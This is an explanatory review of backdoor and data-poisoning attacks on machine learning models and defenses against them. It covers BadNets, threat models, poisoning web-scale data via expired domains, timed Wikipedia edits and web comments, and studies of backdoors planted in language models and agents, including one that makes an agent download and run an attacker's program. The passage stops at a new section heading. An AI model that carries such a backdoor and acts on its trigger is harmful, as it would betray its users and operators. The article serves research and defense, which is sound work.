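# Do backdoor attacks and defenses work in deployed machine learning systems?

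## What a backdoor is and what laboratory studies assume

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine learning model. It appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, a physical object or a phrase. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. Computer scientists also call this a "trojan", and the *trojan* entry in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the two terms as interchangeable.

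Backdoors are possible because a neural network learns rules, such as how to recognise a stop sign, through training instead of having them written by a programmer. The network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, and training changes them step by step until the outputs match the labels of many example images. An attacker who controls some of the examples, or the training itself, can add another rule, which a person can't easily see by reading the weights.

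Two other attacks are easy to confuse with backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. The attacker has to compute the alteration to suit the model, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger freely. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but attackers have also used it to make a model worse at everything, which the owner can see from any accuracy test. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) draws both comparisons. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) adds that a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, once on the model and once on the input.

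### The standard experiment

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, ran the experiment that later researchers used as a template. They used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network that sorts the images into ten classes. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped each copy by lighting up a single pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies false labels. They had checked that this corner is always dark in the original images. In one version, stamped copies of one digit received the label of another, and they tested all 90 ordered pairs of digits. In another, every stamped digit received the label of the next digit up. After training on the mixture of original and stamped images, the network still classified unstamped digits correctly but gave stamped digits the attacker's label.

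The researchers repeated the procedure with photographs of US traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers falsely labeled stop signs bearing a trigger as speed limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it.

In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the customer specifies the network's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers). The attacker therefore can't add a second network that looks for the trigger and overrules the one that reads the sign, because the customer would notice it. A single network of the agreed design has to learn both tasks, and the attacker can only influence its weights.

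That scenario is an example of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker and the defender know, can access and can change. In the main threat model of *BadNets*, a customer sends data and an architecture to an outside company for training, gets weights back, and accepts them if their accuracy on some held-back images reaches an agreed level. The outside company is the attacker, and it may add images, change labels, alter the settings of the training algorithm or write the weights by hand. In some of the digit runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the number of images per training step before the training error would settle. An attacker who can only add images to somebody else's data set cannot change these settings, so even this textbook experiment does not carry over unchanged to every kind of attacker.

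### Measuring an attack

Researchers describe a poisoning attack with three numbers, illustrated here with an invented example. A training set contains 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and an attacker wants the model to classify stamped images as 7s. The attacker stamps 50 images of other digits and relabels them as 7s.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has added or altered. In this example it is 50 / 1,000, or 5%. If the attacker had added 50 stamped copies and left the originals in place, as Gu and colleagues did, the rate would be 50 / 1,050, or about 4.8%.

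Suppose the trained model is then tested on 200 fresh images, 20 of each digit, without the stamp. It labels 190 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 190 / 200 = 95%. If an honestly trained model of the same design gets 192 right, or 96%, the attack has lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point, which few owners would find suspicious.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If an attacker stamps the 180 test images that are not 7s and the model calls 162 of them 7s, the rate is 162 / 180 = 90%. The definition in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) leaves out the 20 real 7s, since a model that calls them 7s is right. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, instead give a formula that averages over the whole test set. This changes little in the invented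 case (182 / 200 = 91%, if the model also gets all the stamped 7s right). But under that formula a clean model that ignores the stamp would score about 10% from the real 7s alone, and about 50% in a task with two equally common classes. Readers who compare success rates across papers need to know which formula each paper uses.

None of these numbers measures how hard it was to get the 50 images into the data set, or whether the attacker could show the stamp to a working system.

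### Ways in, and ways to defend

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, the code or the weights, according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defense papers from 2018 to 2025. Gao and colleagues list six points in a model's production where an attack can occur, and all six fit into these three categories.

The data route needs the least access. The attacker leaves poisoned examples where a developer will collect them, such as on web pages or in a public data set that relies on volunteers. On the weights route, the attacker changes the model itself. A company that trains models for others can do this, and so can anyone who publishes a model for download. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model and send their changes to a server that merges them, so a participant can send changes that contain a backdoor. An attacker with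 access to the machine may also alter a deployed model in memory.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor through the training code. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the attacker changes the code that computes the training error so that it creates poisoned inputs during training. The attacker never sees the training data or the finished model. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) explains that this attack matters because many organisations train on their own private data and machines, using a pipeline that only trusted administrators can access. An attacker who needs access to the data or training environment may be unable to attack them. But these organisations do use outside code, and machine learning code often lacks tests that would detect this kind of change.

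Defenses fall into five families. Data cleaning finds suspicious training examples and deletes them before training starts. Robust training changes the training procedure so that a small group of strange examples has little influence on the result. Model inspection looks for signs of a backdoor in the finished model without knowing the trigger, either by trigger inversion (searching for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor if the model had one) or by weight analysis (examining the parameters without running the model on inputs). Backdoor removal retrains the model on clean examples or cuts out the parts of the network that seem to respond to the trigger, sometimes without first establishing that the model has a backdoor. Run-time filtering checks each input as it arrives and holds back those that seem to contain a trigger.

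Which of these defenses someone can use depends on what they have access to. Someone who downloads a finished model never sees its training data, so they cannot clean it. A customer who pays for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data, usually for a particular task) through a closed commercial service cannot inspect the weights. According to Abad and colleagues, less than 5% of published defenses act before training, 33% work during training, and nearly 60% work on a model after training, when any backdoor planted by an attacker would already be in the model.

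### Yao's question

By 2020, researchers were developing a growing number of attacks and defenses, nearly all under conditions they had set themselves. In *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, Yao (2020) asked whether these attacks and defenses would work in real systems with practical constraints, and what new difficulties would arise there. Yao singled out three assumptions.

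Many defenses at the time required the defender to have examples containing the trigger. Yao objected that in a real system the defender has no way to know which training examples are poisoned or what the trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion defense that Yao helped develop, instead requires a small set of clean examples.

Most attacks assumed a victim who trains a model from scratch. Yao pointed out that practitioners usually take a large model already trained by a company such as Google and adapt it to their own task, which can remove a backdoor. Yao therefore designed the latent backdoor to survive adaptation. Gu and colleagues had already considered a victim who adapts a model, in their case a user who downloads one that reads US traffic signs and retrains it for Swedish signs.

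Most researchers also added their triggers by editing pixels in image files. Someone standing in front of a face recognition camera at a door cannot edit the files it produces and can only wear or hold something, so Yao and colleagues ran a face recognition study with accessories as triggers. *BadNets* had also briefly covered physical triggers, but with only one photographed stop sign.

### Assumptions that others have questioned since

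The attacker in *BadNets* chooses the label of each poisoned image. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) calls it more realistic to assume that the attacker cannot control labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects threats, but antivirus software or some other outside process assigns the label. An attack in which every altered example keeps its correct label is called a clean-label attack. Control of labels is still a normal assumption, however. The attackers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) and *Diversity Matters* (2026) both relabel the examples they poison. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* can also choose examples from the complete clean training set, but does not know the victim's architecture or training procedure.

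How much the attacker should know is a matter of real disagreement, and it goes back to the beginning. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes an attacker who does not know the architecture and has no training data except the poisoned examples, perhaps a single dishonest member of a data collection team. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* the attacker has full knowledge of the architecture and the training procedure, and can draw on similar data. The paper's defence of this choice is that most developers use the same few standard designs and that public data exist for most tasks, which is a fair argument for image recognition and a weaker one where a company keeps its data and design to itself. (An appendix to the paper does consider an attacker with different data and a different architecture.)

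Studies also differ in how much of the training data they assume the attacker controls. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) describes what it calls the standard threat model, in which the attacker may manipulate up to half of the training set and knows the architecture, the training algorithm and the defenses that might be in use. These assumptions suit a paper that proposes a defense, because a detector should be tested against a strong attacker. In a paper that proposes an attack, they may make the attack look more dangerous than it is. *Mithridates* (2023) considers the attacker's costs instead. Poisoning data through one account may be cheap and inconspicuous, but costs grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data compromised, because online platforms moderate posts, data collectors may set a quota for each source, and additional accounts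 need upkeep. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) assumes even less access, with an attacker who supplies the images of only one class and knows nothing about the model or anyone else's data.

Researchers have raised doubts about physical triggers for sound as well as images. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) objects that earlier attacks using a single all-purpose trigger required the attacker to know the original model's training data, and that some required playing the trigger at an exact moment, such as the very start of a recording. An attacker in a room with a live microphone can rarely control the timing that precisely.

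Laboratory studies also make generous assumptions about what the defender has. Yao replaced poisoned examples with clean ones, but Abad and colleagues consider access to clean training data unrealistic too when thousands of people download a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face. They would let a study assume that the defender has similar data, but not the original examples. Many defenses also require training additional models, often from scratch. NIST mentions a detector that takes thousands of them to prepare. Papers rarely report running time, so practitioners often cannot tell whether a defense would take too much computing time. The usual tests don't show how a defense would do on a large task. Over 73% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, another collection of very small images, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has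 more than a million images in 1,000 classes.

They are less clear about how often defenses are tested against adaptive attackers, who know the defense in use and design their attacks around it. They write in the introduction that this almost never happens, but by their own count about 58% of the papers include such a test. Perhaps they mean that many of these tests are not thorough. Attackers can read published defenses, so the other 42% or so of the papers leave out an attacker that a deployed system might well face.

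| Common laboratory assumption | Situation in many deployed systems | Source of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The defender holds examples that contain the trigger | The operator does not know the trigger, or whether there is one | Yao |
| The victim trains from scratch | The victim adapts a model that someone else has trained | Yao |
| The attacker edits the digital input | A camera or microphone makes the recording, and the attacker can change only the scene | Yao; *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* |
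| The attacker chooses the labels | An outside process assigns them | NIST |
| The attacker can poison a large share of the data, in any class | Moderation and quotas raise the cost, and a supplier may provide only one class | *Mithridates*; *Wicked Oddities* |
| The attacker knows the architecture and has the victim's data | Outsiders may know neither | *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* |
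| The attacker can reach the data or the training environment | The company trains in-house on private data | *Deep Learning Backdoors* |
| The defender has clean training data | A user who downloads a model gets the weights without the data | Abad and colleagues |
| The defender can train extra models and wait for the answer | Computing budgets and response times are limited | Abad and colleagues |
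| The attacker does not know the defense | The attacker may have read the paper | Abad and colleagues |

The situations on the right do not all occur together. For example, a hobbyist who trains on a public data set closely resembles the victim that laboratory studies assume, and a malicious company that trains models for others can do nearly everything the attacker in *BadNets* can.

### What an attacker must complete, and what a defender can do about it

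An attack on a deployed system must succeed at several steps in succession, and the attack success rate measures only one of them. In an invented example, half of an attacker's attempts get past moderation, half of the backdoors that get in survive data cleaning and later training, the camera captures the trigger properly in 80% of cases, and the attack success rate after these steps is 90%. The chance that one attempt ends in the wrong output is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 18%. A low chance per attempt understates the risk, because an attacker can try again and a single poisoned model in a public repository may reach many users.

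The attacker must first reach the training data, the weights or the code. At this stage, the defender's task is to control who can write to the data and the training program, and to record where each data set and model came from. This is ordinary security and does not require detecting triggers.

Once inserted, a backdoor has to survive both ordinary development and deliberate defenses. Developers remove duplicates and odd examples for reasons unrelated to attackers, and they or their customers may then fine-tune the model on other data. Defenders can also clean the data, train robustly, inspect the model before release and try to remove any backdoor it might contain. Abbasi and colleagues list four aims for defenses, which are to detect a backdoor, to locate or reconstruct its trigger, to repair the model, and to certify it by proving that triggers of some limited kind cannot work. Defenses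 also have to leave the model useful, since a repair that ruins accuracy on clean inputs will not go into production.

Next the attacker has to present the trigger to the running system. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, a notice from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes a trigger as something the adversary can control where the system operates, and as rare enough there not to disturb normal use. These two requirements can conflict. Sunglasses are easy to bring along, but other people who wear them may set off the backdoor. An unusual printed pattern avoids such accidents, but a guard may notice it. The documentation of TrojAI, IARPA's programme on backdoors, adds that a common trigger might appear in the owner's test data. The defender can filter inputs at this stage if the filter is fast enough and does not reject too many legitimate users.

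The wrong output then has to cause harm. If a car's software misreads a stop sign, the result depends on whether the car also uses a map or other sensors, and a forged face match matters less at a door where a guard also checks badges. Limiting the effects of a single output is the defender's only task that requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it also helps against errors no attacker caused.

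Finally, an attacker who wants to use the backdoor more than once has to keep both the poisoned examples and the triggered inputs from being noticed. Defenders can keep records and investigate strange errors. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack detected in operation back to the training examples responsible.

The defender needs to stop only one step of an attack, but usually does not know whether an attack exists. The false positive rate, the share of clean models or inputs that a detector wrongly flags, is therefore as important as the share of backdoors it finds. If a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, one of which has a backdoor, with a detector whose false positive rate is 5%, the detector will flag about 50 clean models and, at best, the one with the backdoor. Somebody then has to examine them all. Abad and colleagues found that most defense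 papers do not discuss what the defense does to a model that has no backdoor.

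## Experiments on how much training data an attacker must reach

Whether an attacker can plant a backdoor through training data depends on how much poisoned data the attack needs and how much of the data an outsider can change. Most researchers have measured only how much the attack needs, by giving themselves control of some share of the training set and recording what the trained model did. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get any data into a large public data set, and left the question of how much an attack needs to the hundreds of papers that already dealt with it.

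### Buying expired domains

The maintainers of large image collections usually publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, instead of the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users then download the images. LAION-400M, for instance, lists about 400 million captioned images. Whoever controls an address can swap the image after the list is published, but cannot change the caption, which is part of the list.

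Addresses change hands because website owners only lease their domain names, and anyone can take over a name when its owner stops paying. Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image data sets, once in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by the number of images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each data set for under $60 a year. With $1,000, an attacker could control 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the data set, according to the paper's text. A table that also covers three newer data sets gives minimum shares of 0.01% to 0.61% for the same budget.

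Older lists of image URLs contain more expired domains. These domains account for 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, and 0.71% of those in LAION-400M. New lists are also vulnerable. On the day of COYO-700M's release, an attacker could have spent $1,000 on expired domains and controlled about 0.1% of its images, because collecting the data had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

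Buying expired domains helps an attacker only if people still download images from the lists. The researchers bought six domains from each data set and logged the incoming requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. They counted a visitor as downloading a data set only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that set and at least half of its requests were for those images. By this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months. They also searched two of the data sets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

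The researchers took a private copy of LAION-400M and replaced 1,000 images, keeping their captions. These images made up 0.00025% of the data set, and an attacker could have bought the domains hosting them for $1,000 in total. The researchers then trained a model that matches images with text. In 60% of cases, the model gave one particular image the label they had chosen for it. In another test, they got a safety filter to flag a particular image as obscene more than 90% of the time. These attacks were not backdoors, because each changed the result for only one image selected in advance. A backdoor would give the attacker a trigger to put on other images, and may well take more data.

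### Timing edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live pages and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use to train language models. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a snapshot. But an edit made just before the snapshot program copies the page stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it.

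The program that makes the English Wikipedia snapshots starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and copies the articles in a fixed order for nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues used the record of earlier snapshots to predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these measurements, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The share was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, with a maximum of 25.3%.

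The researchers calculated these figures without making any edits. They expect that edit limits and bans on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. However, they assumed a single attempt per article, and an attacker who cared about only a few articles could keep trying.

How much of a language model's training data this amounts to depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, took the data behind OLMo, a language model whose developers publish everything they use. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of it, so they put the reachable share at up to 0.27%. Dolma 3, a newer collection for the same family of models, contains far more ordinary web pages, and Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of its documents. The same 6.5% would then be about 0.004% of the documents. (The two Wikipedia shares may not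 be in the same unit, so the real drop could be smaller.)

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten image data sets about the problem. By the time of the revised paper, the maintainers of six, including LAION-400M, had added a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the program responsible for about three quarters of the download requests they had logged. When a user turns the check on, the program discards any image that an attacker has swapped.

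The check also discards many harmless images, because website owners resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. A user who runs the check therefore loses 1.8 million images, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and so has a good reason to leave it off. The three newer data sets, which came out after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

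For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed either copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include volunteers' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper does not report that Wikimedia changed how it makes snapshots.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

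Most text for training language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It has no list of addresses for an attacker to buy up and no known schedule for archiving each page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, an older way of putting text on other people's pages. They estimated the chance that a comment would reach the final training data by following it through each stage of data preparation.

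The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from the archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own. The program that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the insertions. These then went through the filters used for Dolma 3, where 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and the like, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. About 5.5% of the extracted insertions therefore survived filtering. Multiplying the 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% rates gives 0.13%, so about one in 750 attempts would succeed.

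At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider within the reach of automated commenting. The 190,000 figure counts every page without a comment section as a failed attempt. A spammer who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments if every site published them, but many sites would not. The researchers worked with saved pages, which do not show what protection a site has against automated posts, and they posted only to their own test sites. They also used only one developer's filters, and other companies may filter more or less strictly.

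The same analysis was also tried on online advertisements, through which an attacker could pay to place text on many sites at once. It failed because the advertisements' content did not appear in the extracted text.

### The 250-document experiments

Until recently, researchers expressed the amount of poison an attack needs as a share of the training data. This implied that larger models would be harder to attack, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

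The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

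Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and it is very high for random words. They regarded an increase in perplexity of more than 50 with the trigger as a clear success.

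The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The poisoning rate was more than twenty times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, but this did not protect the larger models. If anything, the effect was weakest in the smallest model.

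The researchers then tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from the public Pythia series and continued its training on mixtures in which 0.1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. However, when many poisoned examples fell in the same training step, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments. An outsider whose documents are spread thinly over the web would not face this problem. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

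The amount of data an attacker must poison depends heavily on whether the attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. Many laboratory studies use poisoning rates above 1%, but even 1% of 400 million images is 4 million images. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 1% is 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They succeeded with 250 documents, about one six-thousandth of that number. A larger training set makes an attack harder if it needs a fixed share, but easier if it needs a fixed number, because the attacker has more places to leave the same 250 documents.

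Souly and colleagues do not claim that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, they studied only a few simple behaviours, and they did not put the models poisoned in pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) through the later stages that turn them into assistants. In its summary of the study, Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harmful behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The company also argues that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting any data they control into the training set, rather than the number of examples they need, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

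### Whether the backdoor survives later training

After pre-training, developers put a language model through alignment training, which uses examples of good answers and people's preferences between answers to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Outsiders usually cannot tamper with this data, so a backdoor planted during pre-training has to survive alignment training.

Souly and colleagues took models with the German-switching backdoor and trained them on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate slowly fell from close to 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training data, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about why. This further training used more text of the same kind, so it also differs from alignment training.

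Zhang and colleagues had tested real alignment training a year earlier. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then aligned them with standard methods. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, on up to 100% of the test prompts. Another made the model repeat confidential text from its prompt. The third had no trigger and biased the model towards certain products or false facts. The fourth was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. After alignment training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The researchers thought their models, trained on about 5% of the usual OLMo data, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

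Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack with less poison and found that the backdoor still survived alignment when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. That is a million tokens out of 100 billion, only about two and a half times what Souly and colleagues used. So it is at least plausible that a few hundred long documents, or a few thousand short ones, could plant a gibberish backdoor that survives alignment. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations between a user and an assistant, which may have helped the backdoor carry over to a chatbot.

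Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, download and run a program from the attacker's website. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, then turned them into agents through three further stages of training on clean data. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command, reasoning that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times.

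For the largest model, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time when the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer. Success averaged 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker had to place in the agent's input. On tasks without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. The 92.7% rate came from poisoned documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose. Poisoning with example conversations like those Zhang and colleagues used gave a rate of only 3.2%.

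The behaviour survived, but it required much more poisoned data than the gibberish did. With the rare-character trigger and the full 0.1% of poisoned data, about 500,000 documents, the success rate was 20.0%. It fell to 0.8% with about 50,000 documents and was 1.4% with 2,500. The smaller set probably did better by chance, since each result comes from a single run. Thus 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the 250-document study, had only a slight effect on an agent, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. Hu and colleagues always used the same total amount of text, so their experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data was responsible. They also did not test lower poisoning rates with the file-path trigger, which might have remained more effective.

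Models also need more training data to learn a complicated trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested joint triggers, in which between one and ten separate strings had to appear together to activate the backdoor. With nine strings, some models had not learned the rule to the required accuracy after 10,000 training examples, and with ten strings most had not. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will set off by accident may therefore have to insert far more data.

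The evidence conflicts on whether larger models keep more of the poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that praised one brand over its rival. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model's preference for the brand rose by 18.6 percentage points, of which 7.4 remained after fine-tuning. The largest model's preference rose by 19.0 points, of which 2.6 remained. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. One possible reason the results differ is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes, while clean training data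 hardly ever contains the trigger that activates a backdoor. None of the three groups tested a model near the size of those leading companies deploy.

### Comparing the amounts

The table compares the amounts used in these experiments with the access an outsider would need. The page counts in the last column are for an attacker who relies on comments and succeeds in 0.13% of attempts, the rate Graf and colleagues estimated.

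| Aim of the attack | Poisoned data used | Result | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label of one chosen image, without a trigger (Carlini and colleagues) | 1,000 of 400 million images | 60% success | Expired domains; $60 a year would have bought about 40,000 images |
| Gibberish after a trigger, before alignment (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens | Success at every size | About 190,000 pages tried |
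| Malicious command after a rare trigger, in a finished agent (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens | 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts each | About 1.9 million pages tried |
| The same | About 500,000 documents in 100 billion tokens | 20.0% of prompts, with 32 attempts each | About 380 million pages tried |

An attacker could not have poisoned 1% of the images in LAION-400M, a rate used in older attacks, by buying expired domains. All the expired domains together held 0.71% of the images, or about 2.9 million, and not all of those domains were for sale. But an attack that needs only a thousand images would have been more feasible. An attacker could have controlled 40,000 images for less than the price of a good dinner for two, although they would still have had to find images with suitable captions. This method no longer works against users who check hashes.

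For text, the figure of 190,000 pages probably underestimates what an attacker needs, because it combines the number of poisoned documents needed, measured with one kind of document, with an access rate measured with another. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments of Graf and colleagues averaged 37.5 words, so an attacker would need far more than 250 comments to supply as much poison as 250 of those documents. The comments were also in ordinary English, so a quality filter is less likely to reject them than the 250 documents, which ended in gibberish.

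Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the poison for gibberish attacks and for attacks that make a model repeat its instructions, but kept about two thirds of the false claims intended to change a model's beliefs. Zhang and colleagues likewise expected that a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish but would miss most of their other poison. The gibberish backdoor, which needs the fewest documents, is therefore also the easiest to filter out. The ordinary prose that Hu and colleagues used would be much harder to find, but a few thousand documents of it achieved very little in their experiments.

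Wikipedia might suit an attacker better than comments, because an article can hold a long passage and 6.5% of its millions of articles is far more than 250. But a volunteer or an automatic filter would notice several hundred random words in an article more easily than a subtle change, and the attacker would have to time each edit. These estimates all concern public data. For data that companies collect privately, the main evidence is practitioners' accounts of who can reach it.

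### When the attacker does not set the labels

An attacker who buys a domain can change an image hosted there but not its caption. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for captions that already suited their purpose and replaced the matching images. A person who compared the new images with the captions could have noticed that they didn't match.

A clean-label attack avoids this mismatch, but it is harder because the model can learn the correct label without using the trigger. If a picture of a dog carries a trigger and the label "dog", the model can learn the label from the dog alone. The attacker has to choose or alter the examples so that the trigger helps the model more than the ordinary features do. Falsely labelled examples do not have this weakness, because only the trigger explains the label.

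Malware detection is a practical case in which outsiders can submit files but do not label them. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi and Meyer, 2020) studied an attacker who contributes to the shared threat feeds on which companies train their detectors. The attacker submits harmless files that share an unusual combination of features. The feed correctly labels them harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to treat the combination as a sign of a harmless file. The attacker can then give malware the same features.

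Severi and Meyer chose the features using existing methods for explaining a model's decisions, which show which features influence a detector most. They report effective attacks on several kinds of detector, with Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. Changing the wrong bytes can break a program, while a picture stays recognizable after a few pixels change, so they wrote a tool that adds the trigger to a Windows program without affecting what it does. They used comparable methods for the other two file types. They also tried several defenses and found it difficult to block the attacks completely, especially when the poisoned files resembled ordinary ones. Their attacker can easily submit files, because the feeds exist to collect them, but must still submit enough of them, and the company must choose to train on them.

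### Federated learning

In federated learning, participants send the server changes to a shared model but not their data, so the server cannot filter out poisoned examples. But the attacker has to compromise or imitate real devices rather than poison documents, and the server usually asks only a few devices to contribute in each round.

Suppose, for example, that a million phones take part, an attacker controls 1,000 of them (0.1%), and the server picks 100 phones at random for each round. The chance that a round includes at least one of the attacker's phones is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. All the changes come from honest participants in roughly nine rounds out of ten, and the attacker supplies only one change in a hundred in most of the others. If the server limits the size of each change, the attacker can move the model only slightly each time, and the honest rounds in between may undo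 part of the effect. An experiment in which the attacker supplies a tenth of the changes in every round would correspond to about 100,000 compromised phones.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) critically evaluates poisoning attacks on federated learning under production conditions, including a realistic share of compromised devices. Its main results concern attacks that lower the shared model's overall accuracy. These results don't necessarily apply to backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. A server that rejects updates for lowering overall accuracy may therefore not reject a backdoor.

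## Experiments on models that users download and adapt

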